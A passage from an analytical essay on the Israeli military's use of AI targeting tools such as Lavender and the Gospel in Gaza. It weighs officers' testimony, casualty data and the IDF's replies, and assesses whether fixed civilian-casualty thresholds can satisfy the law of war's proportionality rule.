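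Just Security also considers the military's probable argument that early in the war it could not get better information in time, and that a rough estimate was better than none. This is a fair point about the first days, and about urgent strikes at any time. It applies less well to strikes on sleeping men, because officers already knew from the tracker which house to watch. Gaza is about 25 miles long, drones cover all of it day and night, and Just Security argues that the army could have looked at any building within minutes. Drone footage could not have shown how many people were under a roof, but it could have shown children going in or laundry for three families.

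According to media reports summarised by Just Security, American officers and the army's own staff repeatedly warned senior Israeli officials that the method was inaccurate. The army kept using it. In +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb* (2025), two intelligence sources said that in May 2025 the army was bombing homes full of families while recording them as empty or nearly so. It marked a neighbourhood "green" when the system showed that between 0 and 20 percent of the population remained. The software then reduced the estimate for each house accordingly, so that a house of ten counted as two. One source said that the part of Khan Younis he had been working on was green on the map but clearly still inhabited.

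That month a strike in Khan Younis hit the home of two doctors, Alaa and Hamdi al-Najjar. It killed nine of their ten children, and Hamdi al-Najjar died of his wounds a few days later. The army said it had targeted suspects and that the area had been evacuated. Neither source links the strike to a particular estimate, and the military had not replied to the magazine by the time it published. But a reading that showed the whole sector as evacuated is the kind of information that would have led an officer to expect few people in the house.

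### The hours between the alert and the bomb

Abraham's sources said that a long time sometimes passed between the tracker reporting a man at home and the air force bombing the house, so even a correct alert could be out of date. One officer described a target who was home at 8 p.m. but had moved to another house with his family before the bomb fell at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the bombed building. The incident was one reason the officer agreed to speak.

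Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family home when the intended target was not there. Another officer said this had happened to him "many times". Sometimes officers confirmed the location again before the strike, and sometimes it was enough that the man had been in the house within the last few hours. Checking again just before the bombing would have caught most of these cases and taken far less time than investigating the man himself.

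Ynet's summary of the New York Times inquiry reports that the air force sometimes bombed targets only hours after officers had identified them, which increased the likelihood of errors. A few hours is not enough time to investigate a new target, and the man could move before the strike.

These errors multiply with the ones in the list. As an invented example, suppose 90 of every 100 names are correct and the man is still at home in 80 percent of the strikes on those names. Then 72 strikes in 100 can kill a militant. If the average strike also kills five civilians, 100 strikes kill 500 civilians and 72 militants, or about seven civilians for each militant. The officer approving a single strike would have expected five.

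In previous wars, intelligence staff carried out bomb damage assessment, checking whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to the phone calls of bereaved relatives. The sources said that, to save time, the army dropped this check for the junior operatives whom the software had marked. One of them told Local Call that the air force reported only whether it had destroyed the building, and that officers then moved on to the next target.

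Without those counts, nobody could compare estimates with results, so the model's errors could go unnoticed for months. Only one such comparison has become public, which is too few to show how large the typical error was. +972 Magazine reported in 2025 that the army had recently bombed a school and killed three times as many civilians as the number of people it had estimated were there.

### A ceiling of 20 and an average of far less

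Outsiders have used death counts to study what the strikes did, and the counts are consistent with 20 being the maximum number of expected civilian deaths per strike, not the average. Gaza's health ministry counted some 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, including fighters, or about one for each target the army said it had struck by 10 November 2023. Many targets were launchers, tunnels or buildings whose residents had left, and officers could approve a strike expected to kill two civilians as easily as one expected to kill 20.

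Averages are higher among strikes known to have harmed civilians. The incidents Airwars examined for October 2023 averaged about 8.5 civilian deaths. The National (2024) quotes Airwars's finding that around one in four allegations involved at least ten civilian deaths. Airwars counted at least 65 incidents with 20 or more civilian deaths, roughly one in nine.

Kingsley also cites the group's count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. If all of them happened in October 2023, they would make up 22 percent of that month's incidents.

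A strike that killed 25 people could still have complied with a limit of 20, because the limit applied to the number of deaths estimated beforehand. If the software had estimated 12, the officer who approved the strike followed his orders. Some of these strikes may instead have targeted senior commanders, for whom generals could approve far more deaths. Airwars works from public reports and does not have the army's files, so it cannot tell these cases apart.

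The evidence that families died together is strong. United Nations figures show that in the first month 6,120 people, more than half of all those killed, belonged to 1,340 families. That is an average of four to five deaths per family, though one family could lose members in several strikes. Airwars found that more than nine in ten of the women and children in its data died in residential buildings. When civilians died alongside relatives, an average of at least 15 family members were killed, more than in any other conflict the group has documented. These figures match A.'s account that when he calculated there were one operative and ten others in a house, the ten were usually women and children. But the figures would look much the same if the army had been aiming at tunnels under those houses.

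The south was less safe than the evacuation order implied. In the week after the army told civilians to move south of Wadi Gaza, Airwars located 127 likely strikes there with allegations of civilian harm. Displaced families were crowding into the area. If the software could only subtract people from a house's estimated occupancy, its estimates would have been least accurate there, but no source describes how it treated a sector whose population had grown.

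### The database of dead fighters

The most direct evidence on who died comes from the Israeli army. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, published in August 2025 with Local Call and the Guardian, describes a classified database kept by the Military Intelligence Directorate. It lists 47,653 Palestinians whom the directorate considers active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Sources said the list comes from the groups' own captured documents, which the journalists could not verify. By May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of the people listed, with 7,330 recorded as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead.

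By then, Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. Dividing one number by the other gives the headline figure, and the table shows how much that figure changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Fighters killed | All deaths | Share who were not listed fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and probable deaths in the database | 8,900 | 53,000 | 83% |
| Certain deaths only | 7,330 | 53,000 | 86% |
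| Invented: twice as many fighters died as the database records | 17,800 | 53,000 | 66% |
| Invented: the ministry missed 20,000 deaths, none of them fighters | 8,900 | 73,000 | 88% |

"At least 83%" is therefore too strong. The magazine's own sources said that the number of dead militants is probably higher than the database shows, because it leaves out militants the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. The ministry's toll is probably too low as well, which has the opposite effect on the percentage. Crawford (2025), in *Human Toll in Gaza*, reports a toll of 67,075 by 3 October 2025 and notes that public health experts think it may significantly undercount violent deaths. Nobody knows how many of the missing are fighters.

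Israeli leaders' public claims differ widely from the database. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu put the ratio of civilian to militant deaths at about one to one in 2024. In January 2025 the departing chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said that Israel had killed 20,000 militants. The death toll was just over 45,000 at the end of December, so even his figure would mean that about 56 percent of the dead were civilians. Sources told the journalists that numbers of this size probably came from an older tally by the army's Southern Command, which had no list of names and relied largely on commanders' reports from the field.

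Such reports can be uncertain even for a single strike. After the attack on Ibrahim Biari in Jabalia, for example, the military said it had killed "scores" of militants with him. Common Dreams reports that Airwars could not establish the number and entered a range of 12 to 24 fighters. A count of named people, each supported by specific intelligence, is more trustworthy than such estimates, even if it is incomplete.

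The military has given two answers about the database. At the end of July 2025, its spokesperson sent a statement that did not dispute the findings and described the count as a complex process drawing on many intelligence sources. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, the military said it wanted to rephrase its response and called the figures "incorrect". It did not give other figures or immediately explain the change. It had already confirmed that the database exists.

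According to the second reply, the army's count draws on bomb damage assessment. This seems to conflict with the officers' claim that the army abandoned those checks for junior men. Most of the 8,900 were junior, so the army must have learned of thousands of such deaths somehow, perhaps later, from intercepted calls, ground troops or captured documents. The officers' claim is probably accurate for the hours after a strike, when they moved on to the next target, but less reliable as an account of everything the army eventually learned.

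The database also bears on Lavender's accuracy. Lavender's reported success rate implies that it correctly identified 33,300 militants, which looked implausible against an estimate of 30,000 Hamas members. The database lists 47,653 members of the two groups, so the figure is possible, though Lavender would have had to find 70 percent of them. The army could compare Lavender's list with the database name by name to learn how often Lavender was right at each rating cut-off it used, but no such comparison has been reported.

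Data on later deaths are consistent with the database. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports that about 94 percent of the people killed in the offensive that Israel resumed in March 2025 were civilians, based on data from Acled, an independent organisation that tracks violence. During those months, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the army was bombing mostly low-level men in areas it had marked as empty. The Acled figure covers the whole offensive, including ground fire, not only the bombing of homes.

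### Why the totals do not isolate a cause

A critic quoted in the NZ Herald's copy of the Washington Post investigation argued that lower standards on civilian casualties, faster target production and doubtful accuracy together produced a higher death count. The military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". Both claims could be partly true. Hypothetically, if better data cut the average number of civilian deaths per strike from eight to five, but faster target production raised the number of strikes from 1,000 to 3,000, total civilian deaths would rise from 8,000 to 15,000.

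The causes also multiply one another's effects, so the deaths can't be divided cleanly among them. If software triples the number of strikes and a higher limit doubles the deaths in each, deaths rise sixfold, adding five for every one there would otherwise have been. Tripling the strikes alone would have added two, and doubling the deaths per strike alone would have added one. The other two result from the combination, so it would be arbitrary to assign them to the programmers or to the commanders. Unguided bombs raise the number further by destroying a whole house where a smaller weapon might have destroyed one room.

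Hamas's conduct also affects the death toll. When its fighters store weapons in apartment blocks or dig under them, more civilians are near whatever the army attacks, and some would have died even under the strictest limits. Hamas's conduct explains less about the civilians killed in strikes on junior operatives asleep at home, because the army chose the time and place. The total death count covers both kinds of strike, along with shelling and ground fighting, and the health ministry does not separate fighters from civilians.

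The effect of the 5 November 2023 change to the casualty limit is hard to isolate, even though the army used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in both October and November. By 5 November, Israeli troops had entered northern Gaza and hundreds of thousands of people had moved south, and a week-long truce began on 24 November. Any of these could have raised or lowered deaths per strike after the change.

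## The Israeli military's account of the procedure

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has answered these allegations mainly by describing its rules. Its fullest description is the web page *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), which it first published on 18 June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. The rules come from a standing order of the Intelligence Directorate that binds all IDF intelligence officers. The page summarises the order but does not reproduce its text.

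Under the order, intelligence staff may mark a person as a target if they identify him as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or if he takes a direct part in hostilities. They may mark a building if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. A rescue worker who neither fights nor belongs to the military wing is not a target under these rules. If engineers trained Lavender on such workers as examples of Hamas operatives, as one of Abraham's sources said, they used a wider definition than the order's definition of a target.

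### From analyst to commander

The military's page covers the analyst, the intelligence officer and the commander. An Israeli military source described the stages in between at a briefing in September 2026, which JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* reports. Together the two accounts give this order:

1. An analyst identifies the target. If the Gospel or Lavender pointed to it, the analyst has to examine the intelligence independently.
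2. An authorised intelligence officer, who is not the analyst, approves the identification.
3. Planners who took no part in the intelligence work prepare the strike.
4. Legal advisers review both the intelligence and the plan.
5. An operational commander approves the strike, rejects it or sends it back for more work.
6. New information can lead the commander to reconsider before the attack.

Before any attack, officers must compare the expected harm to civilians with the expected military advantage. The military says they do this for each specific strike and "not categorically".

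This procedure has more stages than the one the officers describe, but the military does not say how many sources an analyst needs, how long the examination should take or how senior the approving officer must be. Before the war, the army required two independent sources, according to people who spoke to The Washington Post. *The airstrikes we canceled*, by an air force reservist, says two are still necessary for intelligence targets "such as a commander or a weapons depot". It does not mention junior operatives, for whom officers say the army cut the requirement.

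The military says that a person's inclusion in the Lavender database cannot be the sole basis for treating him as a target. This rule is also looser than it appears, because an officer who checks the listing and then hears a man's voice on the phone has, strictly speaking, two pieces of information. The requirement that analysts independently verify that a target meets the legal definition is much stricter. The check B. described would fail it, because a male voice is not evidence that someone belongs to an armed group.

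The page also leaves unclear which rules applied at the start of the war. On it, the military describes the regulations "in force" and says it reviews and updates the standing order as needed. In January 2025 it said these reviews included lessons from the war. The June 2024 order may therefore have been stricter than the one officers worked under in October 2023, and the military has not published a history of the changes.

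The military also does not mark what it added in the October 2026 update. Much of the page is clearly older. The Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) already attributes to the military the statements that the Gospel points analysts to objects, not people, and that analysts must apply the standing order. In January 2025 the military described the tools, as the page does, as aids for cross-referencing existing intelligence, and said it had explained this before. The most likely addition is the list of frequently asked questions at the end. There the military denies that AI "independently selects targets", which is close to the wording it used against "Naza" less than three weeks earlier. The older-sounding parts of the page say "autonomously" instead. The answers add no new facts about the procedure.

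### What the military has said since 2023

In the first weeks of the war, the military advertised the Gospel's speed, for example in its announcement of 2 November 2023. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports military sources' claim that AI generated targets much faster than analysts could. By June 2024 the military was saying that the tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own".

These statements are compatible if "target" meant a proposal in 2023 and an approved target in 2024. Software that only finds candidates can also save much time without shortening the human check. If an analyst used to spend nine hours finding a suspicious building and one hour examining it (invented figures), software that does the searching would let him examine ten buildings in the same ten hours. To go any faster, the army would have to add analysts or shorten the examinations. The military has publicly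 described how quickly it produces targets, but not how long analysts spend examining each one.

The Israeli military made its strongest denial in April 2024, when Abraham's report on Lavender appeared. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who might be one. It called Lavender "simply a database" and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. The full text is in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

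That denial is hard to reconcile with the earlier lecture in which Colonel Yoav, a serving officer, described a tool that does roughly this. Both could be true if the army had stopped using the tool by April 2024, or if it does not count ranking people by their resemblance to militants as a prediction. When the Guardian asked about the lecture, the military said more narrowly that no AI system chooses targets for attack. That could be true even if a system ranks thousands of people and officers choose which of them to attack. The military has since relied mainly on this narrower denial, including in its replies to "Naza".

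The military says that the Lavender database holds information on operatives of armed groups, but that being in it does not identify a person as a target. It has not made clear who or what decided which of Gaza's 2.3 million people belonged in the database. It says that analysts had already assessed and categorised the underlying intelligence, which may mean that they decided. It has not explained how a person's name gets in, whether people have scores, or how many names there are.

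The IDF (2024) replied to the New York Times in a statement published on 27 December that has no figures for expected civilian deaths. The military wrote that its directives always required commanders to apply the law, and that the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels and Hamas's presence among civilians affected its choice of targets and the precautions it could take. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* reports that the military also confirmed it had changed the rules for approving strikes.

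On 26 January the IDF (2025) published a longer reply, in which it admitted more than in anything else it has released on the subject. It said that the fighting of 7 October had "required an immediate adjustment of the relevant operational regulations" and that adjustments continued throughout the conflict. It added that some authorities were not delegated down the chain of command, which implies that others were.

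In that reply the military also addressed three officers' claim to the newspaper that some units considered a man a confirmed militant if Lavender listed him. It said that it was "currently unaware" of such cases and that they would breach its protocols, but it did not say that no unit had done this. It suggested that the officers might not have known the facts or might not have seen a commander later overrule such a decision.

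The military also acknowledged that it had occasionally relied on the evacuation rate of a whole neighbourhood to estimate casualties, though it called the newspaper's account partial and flawed. It accepted that officers often lacked the time or resources for better methods in "certain phases of the conflict", and argued that using cruder ones was lawful because the law requires only what is feasible. It said its methods had high accuracy rates but gave no figures.

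The reservist rates the estimate more highly than the officers do. He says it also used aerial imagery and information on whether people had heeded evacuation calls, and that it could rise as well as fall. In al-Mawasi, the zone in southern Gaza that Israel designated for displaced people, the estimated population at times reached about 300 percent of its pre-war level. So at least in that area, and at some stage of the war, the army did not simply subtract people from the pre-war population. He does not say when this began or whether it applied to single houses.

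### The replies to "Naza"

The IDF first responded to "Naza" on 11 September 2026, the day after the premiere, when it had not yet seen the film. It said that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served in the military, and that many of the claims concerned matters that junior soldiers would not know about. At the September briefing, the military source complained that the directors had not asked for comment before the release or supplied a copy. The ten-page response that Fabian reported on 1 October came after a military representative had watched the film.

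*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that in that response the military said AI "has never independently selected targets", that an evacuation warning does not permit officers to disregard civilians who remain, and that the military assesses the results of its strikes. Its spokespeople also argued that the interviewees, as intelligence staff, knew only the first stages of a longer process.

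This last argument has some force against claims about final approvals, such as the one about 500 civilians, but almost none against claims about Lavender. Intelligence staff check proposed names in the first stages, so they are the people who would know how carefully it was done. A planner or legal adviser at a later stage would see a file that named a militant, and might be unable to tell that the check had taken 20 seconds.

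The military fairly complains that outsiders cannot question anonymous witnesses, but it does not need their names to check how its own officers handled Lavender's lists. It also says that any soldier who sees a violation must report it, including the people in the film. GreatReporter writes that on 11 October Netanyahu demanded that Israel's top legal, military and security officials identify the participants and put them on trial. That demand gives witnesses a strong reason not to come forward and have their accounts tested.

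### A limit, or a rule about who approves

In January 2025 the Israeli military said that the New York Times had given the incorrect impression of "a sweeping authority" to endanger up to 20 civilians in each air strike. It said that its regulations can require approval from a higher level when the estimate of civilian harm "exceeds different thresholds", but do not "generally authorize the acceptable number of civilians who may be endangered". In October 2026 it responded that binding directives had never granted "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander.

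So the military accepts that it used numerical thresholds but disputes what they meant. Some summaries obscure this. David Israel (2026), in *Israeli military rejects documentary's claims of deliberate civilian targeting*, writes that the military denied having automatic casualty thresholds, which a reader could take as a denial that it had any. According to the reservist, the October response confirmed that exceeding set thresholds requires approval from higher up, in some cases from the chief of staff or the defence minister.

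Suppose the threshold for a mid-ranking officer is 20 civilian deaths, and a strike on a junior operative's house is estimated to kill 12 civilians. On the military's account, the officer is senior enough to decide, but must still ask whether 12 deaths are excessive for this target and refuse if they are. On the account that A. and others give, the officer approves the strike because 12 is below 20. If the officer approved it in both cases, the order, estimate and signature would be identical, and the only difference would be whether the officer had considered if 12 deaths were excessive.

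The military did not give the thresholds in its replies to the New York Times, and press reports on its October 2026 response mention no figures for them. It also has not said that the threshold for mid-ranking officers in October 2023 was anything other than 20. If it had been five, the number that officers could sometimes risk in earlier operations, the military could have ended much of the argument by saying so. It may have reasons to keep the figure secret, since an enemy who knew it could shelter behind that many civilians.

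The rank required to approve a strike also affects how many strikes take place. In August 2026, officers told Ynet's *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'* that the military had raised the approval level for certain strikes to as high as the chief of staff. One officer said that forces now had to refer even sightings of armed men to their superiors and wait, and that several days had passed without a strike. Each request needs a decision from a senior commander, who has little time and is accountable for the result. An order letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes should lead to more of them, even if each officer conducts a proper assessment.

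The military came closest to contradicting the officers outright in January 2025, when it said it had never authorised an attack that "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander" if it expected the attack to endanger more than 100 people. This conflicts with the approval of about 300 deaths that a source described for Ayman Nofal, and with B.'s account of the strike on Wisam Farhat, if each man was the only target. The denial does not cover attacks that also had other targets, and the military says it did attack senior figures who were operating with other militants from essential infrastructure. It claims to have killed scores of militants along with Ibrahim Biari, so the denial does not cover that strike, and the officers who spoke of more than 100 civilians there may be right.

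### Claim by claim

The military makes three separate denials in these statements, though readers often treat them as one. It denies that software decides whom to attack, that its rules let officers skip the review, and that it approved strikes by category. The first denial has its own row in the table because the officers do not allege that software decides whom to attack.

| What officers allege | What the military says | Do they contradict each other? |
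|---|---|---|
| The tools proposed targets and people approved the strikes | AI has never independently selected targets; analysts identify them and commanders decide | No. Both say that a person approves |
| Lavender scored people by how likely they were to be militants | It is a database; in April 2024, that no AI system predicts whether a person is a terrorist | Yes, unless the words have unusual meanings |
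| Some officers spent seconds on a name or treated a listing as confirmation | This would breach protocol; the military is "currently unaware" of it | Not directly. The military describes the rule and has not denied the practice |
| The army itself approved automatic use of Lavender's lists after an accuracy sample | Directives require an independent examination of each target | Yes, if the approval was an order |
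| The army loosened its rules after 7 October | It adjusted its operational regulations | No |
| Mid-ranking officers could risk 20 civilians to kill a junior operative | Thresholds decide who approves; commanders assess every strike, and no number authorises one automatically | Partly. Both describe a threshold but disagree about what happened below it |
| Commanders approved more than 100 expected deaths for one man | Never, if he was the only target | Yes for Nofal and Farhat, on the officers' accounts; unclear for Biari |
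| Someone approved 500 expected deaths for one target | Never, nor anything close | Yes |
| Software estimated civilian deaths crudely from phone activity in an area | Occasional reliance on an area's evacuation rate; accuracy was high | Not on the method, but on how often the army used it and how well it worked |
| The army used only unguided bombs on junior operatives | Aircraft can drop such bombs precisely; the clear majority of all munitions were guided | No. The military's figure covers all targets |
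| The army dropped checks after strikes on junior operatives | It assesses the results of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents | Partly. Hundreds of reviews leave many thousands of strikes |

The military's account contradicts the reporting mainly on what Lavender is and on the largest reported approvals of civilian casualties. The best-known allegations concern the human check on targets, and on that point the military has mainly restated what officers should have done.

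The row on automatic use deserves more weight than it usually gets. If tired officers cut corners, the military can truthfully say that its rules forbade it, but Abraham's sources described a permission that came from above after a test. Either that permission existed alongside the standing order, perhaps as an oral or local instruction, or the sources misunderstood their superiors.

### Attempts to reconcile the accounts

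Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher who served in the Australian infantry, wrote on Opinio Juris in April 2024 that the military's and the officers' accounts can be reconciled. In his view, the military correctly describes what engineers built the tools to do and how targeting should work under written doctrine, while the officers describe what happened in practice. He argues that engineers made the tools to help analysts, and that commanders began using them to validate targets in the shock of October 2023. He points out that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second check.

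The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic who defends the procedure, thought that at most about 50 lawyers were assigned to the command responsible for Gaza. Allowing for shifts and other duties, Elliott guesses that ten were reviewing targets at any time, and he finds it implausible that they could review that many strikes diligently.

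Ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have had almost 17 minutes for each. That is not much time to decide whether a family may die, but it is 50 times as long as B. spent on a name, and many of those early targets came from a bank that lawyers had already checked. The arithmetic therefore shows that the review was hurried, but not that lawyers skipped it. More lawyers would not have caught most of Lavender's mistakes, because lawyers rely on the information in the file, and that information was wrong.

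Brian Cox, a former American military lawyer, criticized the article in the comments below it. He wrote that a lawyer does not need to review every target because commanders learn to apply the law themselves, and that anonymous testimony in newspapers is too weak a basis for accusing an army of war crimes. His first point is reasonable in general but does not help the Israeli military much, because its own source later described legal review as one of the stages a strike passes through. His second point was stronger in April 2024 than it is now, because The New York Times has since interviewed more than 100 people and examined documents, and the military has acknowledged adjusting its rules.

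Elliott and Cox also disagreed about a tool called Fire Factory, which Mimran and his co-author Gal Dahan describe as combining target development with analysis of how to attack the targets. Elliott thinks this is dangerous because intelligence and operations staff should work separately, so that the people who plan attacks do not also decide who deserves to be attacked. Cox replied that armies have no such barrier and are better off without it. The military's source in effect sided with Elliott, because he described the separation of analysts from planners as one of the safeguards. Neither he nor the military's page explains how Fire Factory fits with that separation.

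Elliott's explanation fits the human check well. The military calls the alleged shortcuts a breach, the officers say they took them, and different units may have behaved differently. The New York Times attributed the practice of treating a listing as proof only to some units, as the military itself pointed out. The Post reported that vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours, which also suggests that practice varied a great deal.

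His explanation does not work for the casualty limits, because the officers who describe a limit of 20 say that they were following an order, not breaking one. *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, published by The Cipher Brief, reconciles the two accounts better. It accepts that the army authorised tactical commanders to carry out attacks with a higher expected civilian toll than before, but denies that the thresholds were a quota for every attack to meet. Most of the officers would agree with both statements, since they describe 20 as a maximum. The two sides still dispute whether commanders made a real decision about each attack below the maximum.

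Different units and dates also cannot explain every disagreement between the accounts, such as whether anyone approved 300 expected deaths to kill Nofal and whether Lavender gives people scores.

### The records that would decide it

Records held by the military would settle most of these disputes. The orders of 7 October, 8 October and 5 November 2023 would show whether the numbers were thresholds for approval or permissions to strike. The successive versions of the standing order, and any instruction about Lavender from late October, would show whether the army ever formally dropped the independent examination.

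Logs from the target systems would show how officers applied the rules. If the software recorded when an analyst opened a file and what he looked at, the army could measure the time spent on each name. Ynet quotes an interviewee in "Naza" who described an on-screen map of the neighbourhood where staff could select a building and see how many people a strike might harm. If the tool stored those estimates, the records would show which one each officer saw.

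The most useful figure in the dispute over thresholds would be how often officers refused strikes that fell below them. In a hypothetical example, officers review 1,000 proposed strikes on junior operatives with estimates of one to five civilian deaths, and another 1,000 with estimates of 16 to 20. If they approved 950 of the first group and 300 of the second, they were weighing each case, as the military says. If they approved 950 and 940, they were relying on the threshold instead. Written reasons for individual approvals would also help, provided that officers wrote them at the time.

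The military says it is examining many hundreds of incidents. Properly examining even one strike on a junior operative's home would require the order in force that day, the intelligence on the man, the casualty estimate and the name of the officer who approved the strike.

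## Whether a fixed casualty limit can satisfy the law of war

The main legal question about the reported numbers is whether they were permissions to strike or thresholds for approval, which is disputed. An army may lawfully use a number to decide who approves a strike, but it may use one to allow strikes without further thought only if the number is very low.

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must not launch an attack that they expect to cause excessive harm, and must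 cancel one if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

Israel has never joined the protocol, but it accepts proportionality as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed. Its Supreme Court applied the rule in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings and required the army to judge each case on its own facts. Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, gave the example of a sniper firing from his porch. Soldiers may shoot back even if they hit a neighbour, he wrote, but they may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents.

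### Why the law sets no number

Whether civilian deaths are "excessive" depends on the military advantage expected from the attack, so the same number of deaths can be lawful in one attack and unlawful in another. Suppose officers expect eight civilians to die in each of two strikes. One would destroy a launcher that is about to fire rockets at a town, and the other would kill an off-duty lookout. A treaty that set a fixed limit on deaths would have to allow both strikes or forbid both.

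There is also no unit for converting military advantage into lives, so courts ask what a sensible person would have concluded. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set the test as whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) raises the worry that armies can use such a vague rule as cover, since any army can claim that its ratios are proportionate. That worry is justified for cases in the middle but less so at the extremes, where almost any two commanders would agree on whether the casualties were excessive.

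The military advantage must also be concrete, direct and expected from the attack itself. The size of the massacre on 7 October therefore does not raise the number of civilians whom officers may kill in a strike on a particular fighter. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* distinguishes this rule, in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, from proportionality in self-defence, which concerns how much force a state may use to answer an armed attack. People often confuse the two.

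Counting strikes together makes them easier to justify only if they jointly achieve something they could not achieve individually, such as breaking up a battalion just before an Israeli brigade reaches it. Many governments hold that the military advantage may come from an attack as a whole, a notion that Gillard (2018) discusses separately in a Chatham House paper on proportionality. An army could therefore argue that killing thousands of foot soldiers destroys Hamas's ability to fight, even if one matters little. But it would also have to add up the civilian deaths. If each strike kills one fighter and 15 civilians, 1,000 strikes kill 1,000 fighters and 15,000 civilians, which is the same ratio. A joint effect is hard to claim for strikes whose timing depended on when each man happened to come home.

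### The argument against a standing limit

A standing limit for all junior operatives sets the permitted civilian harm before anyone knows the military advantage of a particular strike. The category reportedly covered every low-ranking member of the military wing, whatever his age or military importance. It could include both a man who fires anti-tank missiles and one who has not picked up a rifle for a year. The military advantage of killing the same man also changes from week to week.

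The most civilian harm that a reasonable commander would accept differs from one attack to another, and the law gives no formula for it. A standing limit therefore keeps officers within the law without further thought only if it is no higher than the lowest such amount among all the attacks it covers.

Suppose, for example, that *H* is one death for an inactive member, four for a rifleman in reserve and 25 for a man about to fire on troops. With a limit of 20, officers who rely on the number alone would carry out unlawful strikes on the first two men and have to ask permission for a lawful strike on the third. Only a limit of one or zero would prevent unlawful strikes on all three.

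The reported limits were far too high to ensure that every strike was proportionate. A limit of 20 would do so only if killing the least important man on the list, at the least useful moment, justified 20 civilian deaths. According to Abraham's sources, the army took a target's importance into account before the war, restricting home bombings to senior commanders in order to respect proportionality.

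A limit on deaths also measures only part of the harm. The treaty rule covers injuries and damage to homes as well as deaths, but a strike that kills 12 people, maims 30 and destroys six apartments could stay within a limit of 20 deaths. The limit also treats all civilians alike. Provost and Wijenayake (2024), in *Collateral kids*, argue that the difference between killing a child and an adult matters in law as well as in morals. If they are right, an officer who knows that children are in the house has to take their presence into account.

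Supporters of the Israeli army usually stress that outsiders cannot judge a strike by its results. *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, published by JINSA, an American security think-tank that supports Israel, argues that criticism must concern the decision to attack, not the outcome, and that nobody can tell whether the harm was excessive without knowing the advantage the commander expected.

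An Israeli commission followed this approach in 2011 when it reviewed the 2002 bombing that killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehade. It found that the harm to civilians had turned out to be disproportionate, but attributed this to faulty intelligence and found no grounds to suspect a crime.

JINSA is right that a strike's legality depends on the decision to launch it, which weakens many claims that rest on death tolls alone. But the same principle makes a standing limit harder to defend, because someone has to make that decision for each strike. An officer who only checks that 15 expected civilian deaths is below a limit of 20 has not considered the military advantage, so the strike would be lawful only by luck.

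### The defence: a number can mark authority

An army cannot refer every strike to its chief of staff, so it has to decide which officers may approve which strikes. The expected number of civilian deaths is a sensible way to sort strikes by seriousness. On this view, the threshold determines which strikes an officer may decide on, but not whether they are lawful.

Article 57 does not prevent this, because it places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" without saying what rank they must hold. The IDF also says that its officers assess each strike individually. Brian Cox, the former American military lawyer who commented on the Opinio Juris article, described formal casualty estimation as a matter of policy, not law. He argued that an army that skips the formal method has not necessarily broken the law. By the same reasoning, following the method and staying under the casualty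 limit does not guarantee that a strike is lawful.

The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that estimating civilian deaths is a legal duty and that other Western armies do it too. It cites Sarit Zehavi, a reserve lieutenant colonel who helped develop the Israeli process, as saying its purpose was to reduce casualties. This is a good defence of the casualty estimate, since an army that made no estimate would be in a much worse legal position.

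However, the film's critics and its witnesses are partly talking about different things. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), a review on an American public radio station's website, explains that "twenty NAZA" meant approval for up to 20 civilian deaths in killing one target, so a term for harm was also used for permission to cause it. Defending the estimate does not settle whether officers were right to treat any number of civilian deaths under 20 as approved.

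### One junior operative and 15 civilians

Suppose Lavender has marked a man as a junior operative, the tracker shows him at home at night, and the software estimates that 15 civilians are in the house. The limit for junior operatives is 20. If an estimate within the limit is enough to approve a strike, the officer compares the two numbers and approves it.

If the limit only marks the officer's authority, he still has to consider what killing the targeted man would achieve. Israel and the United States hold that a member of an armed group's military wing is a lawful target even while asleep, and the Red Cross agrees if his continuous role is to fight. So being at home does not protect him. But the strike would remove only one low-ranking fighter, and it would be expected to kill 15 civilians, injure others and destroy a building. It is hard to see how a reasonable commander could find that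 proportionate, unless the man was about to do something exceptional that officers could not prevent in another way. An officer who weighed the harm against the advantage should normally refuse.

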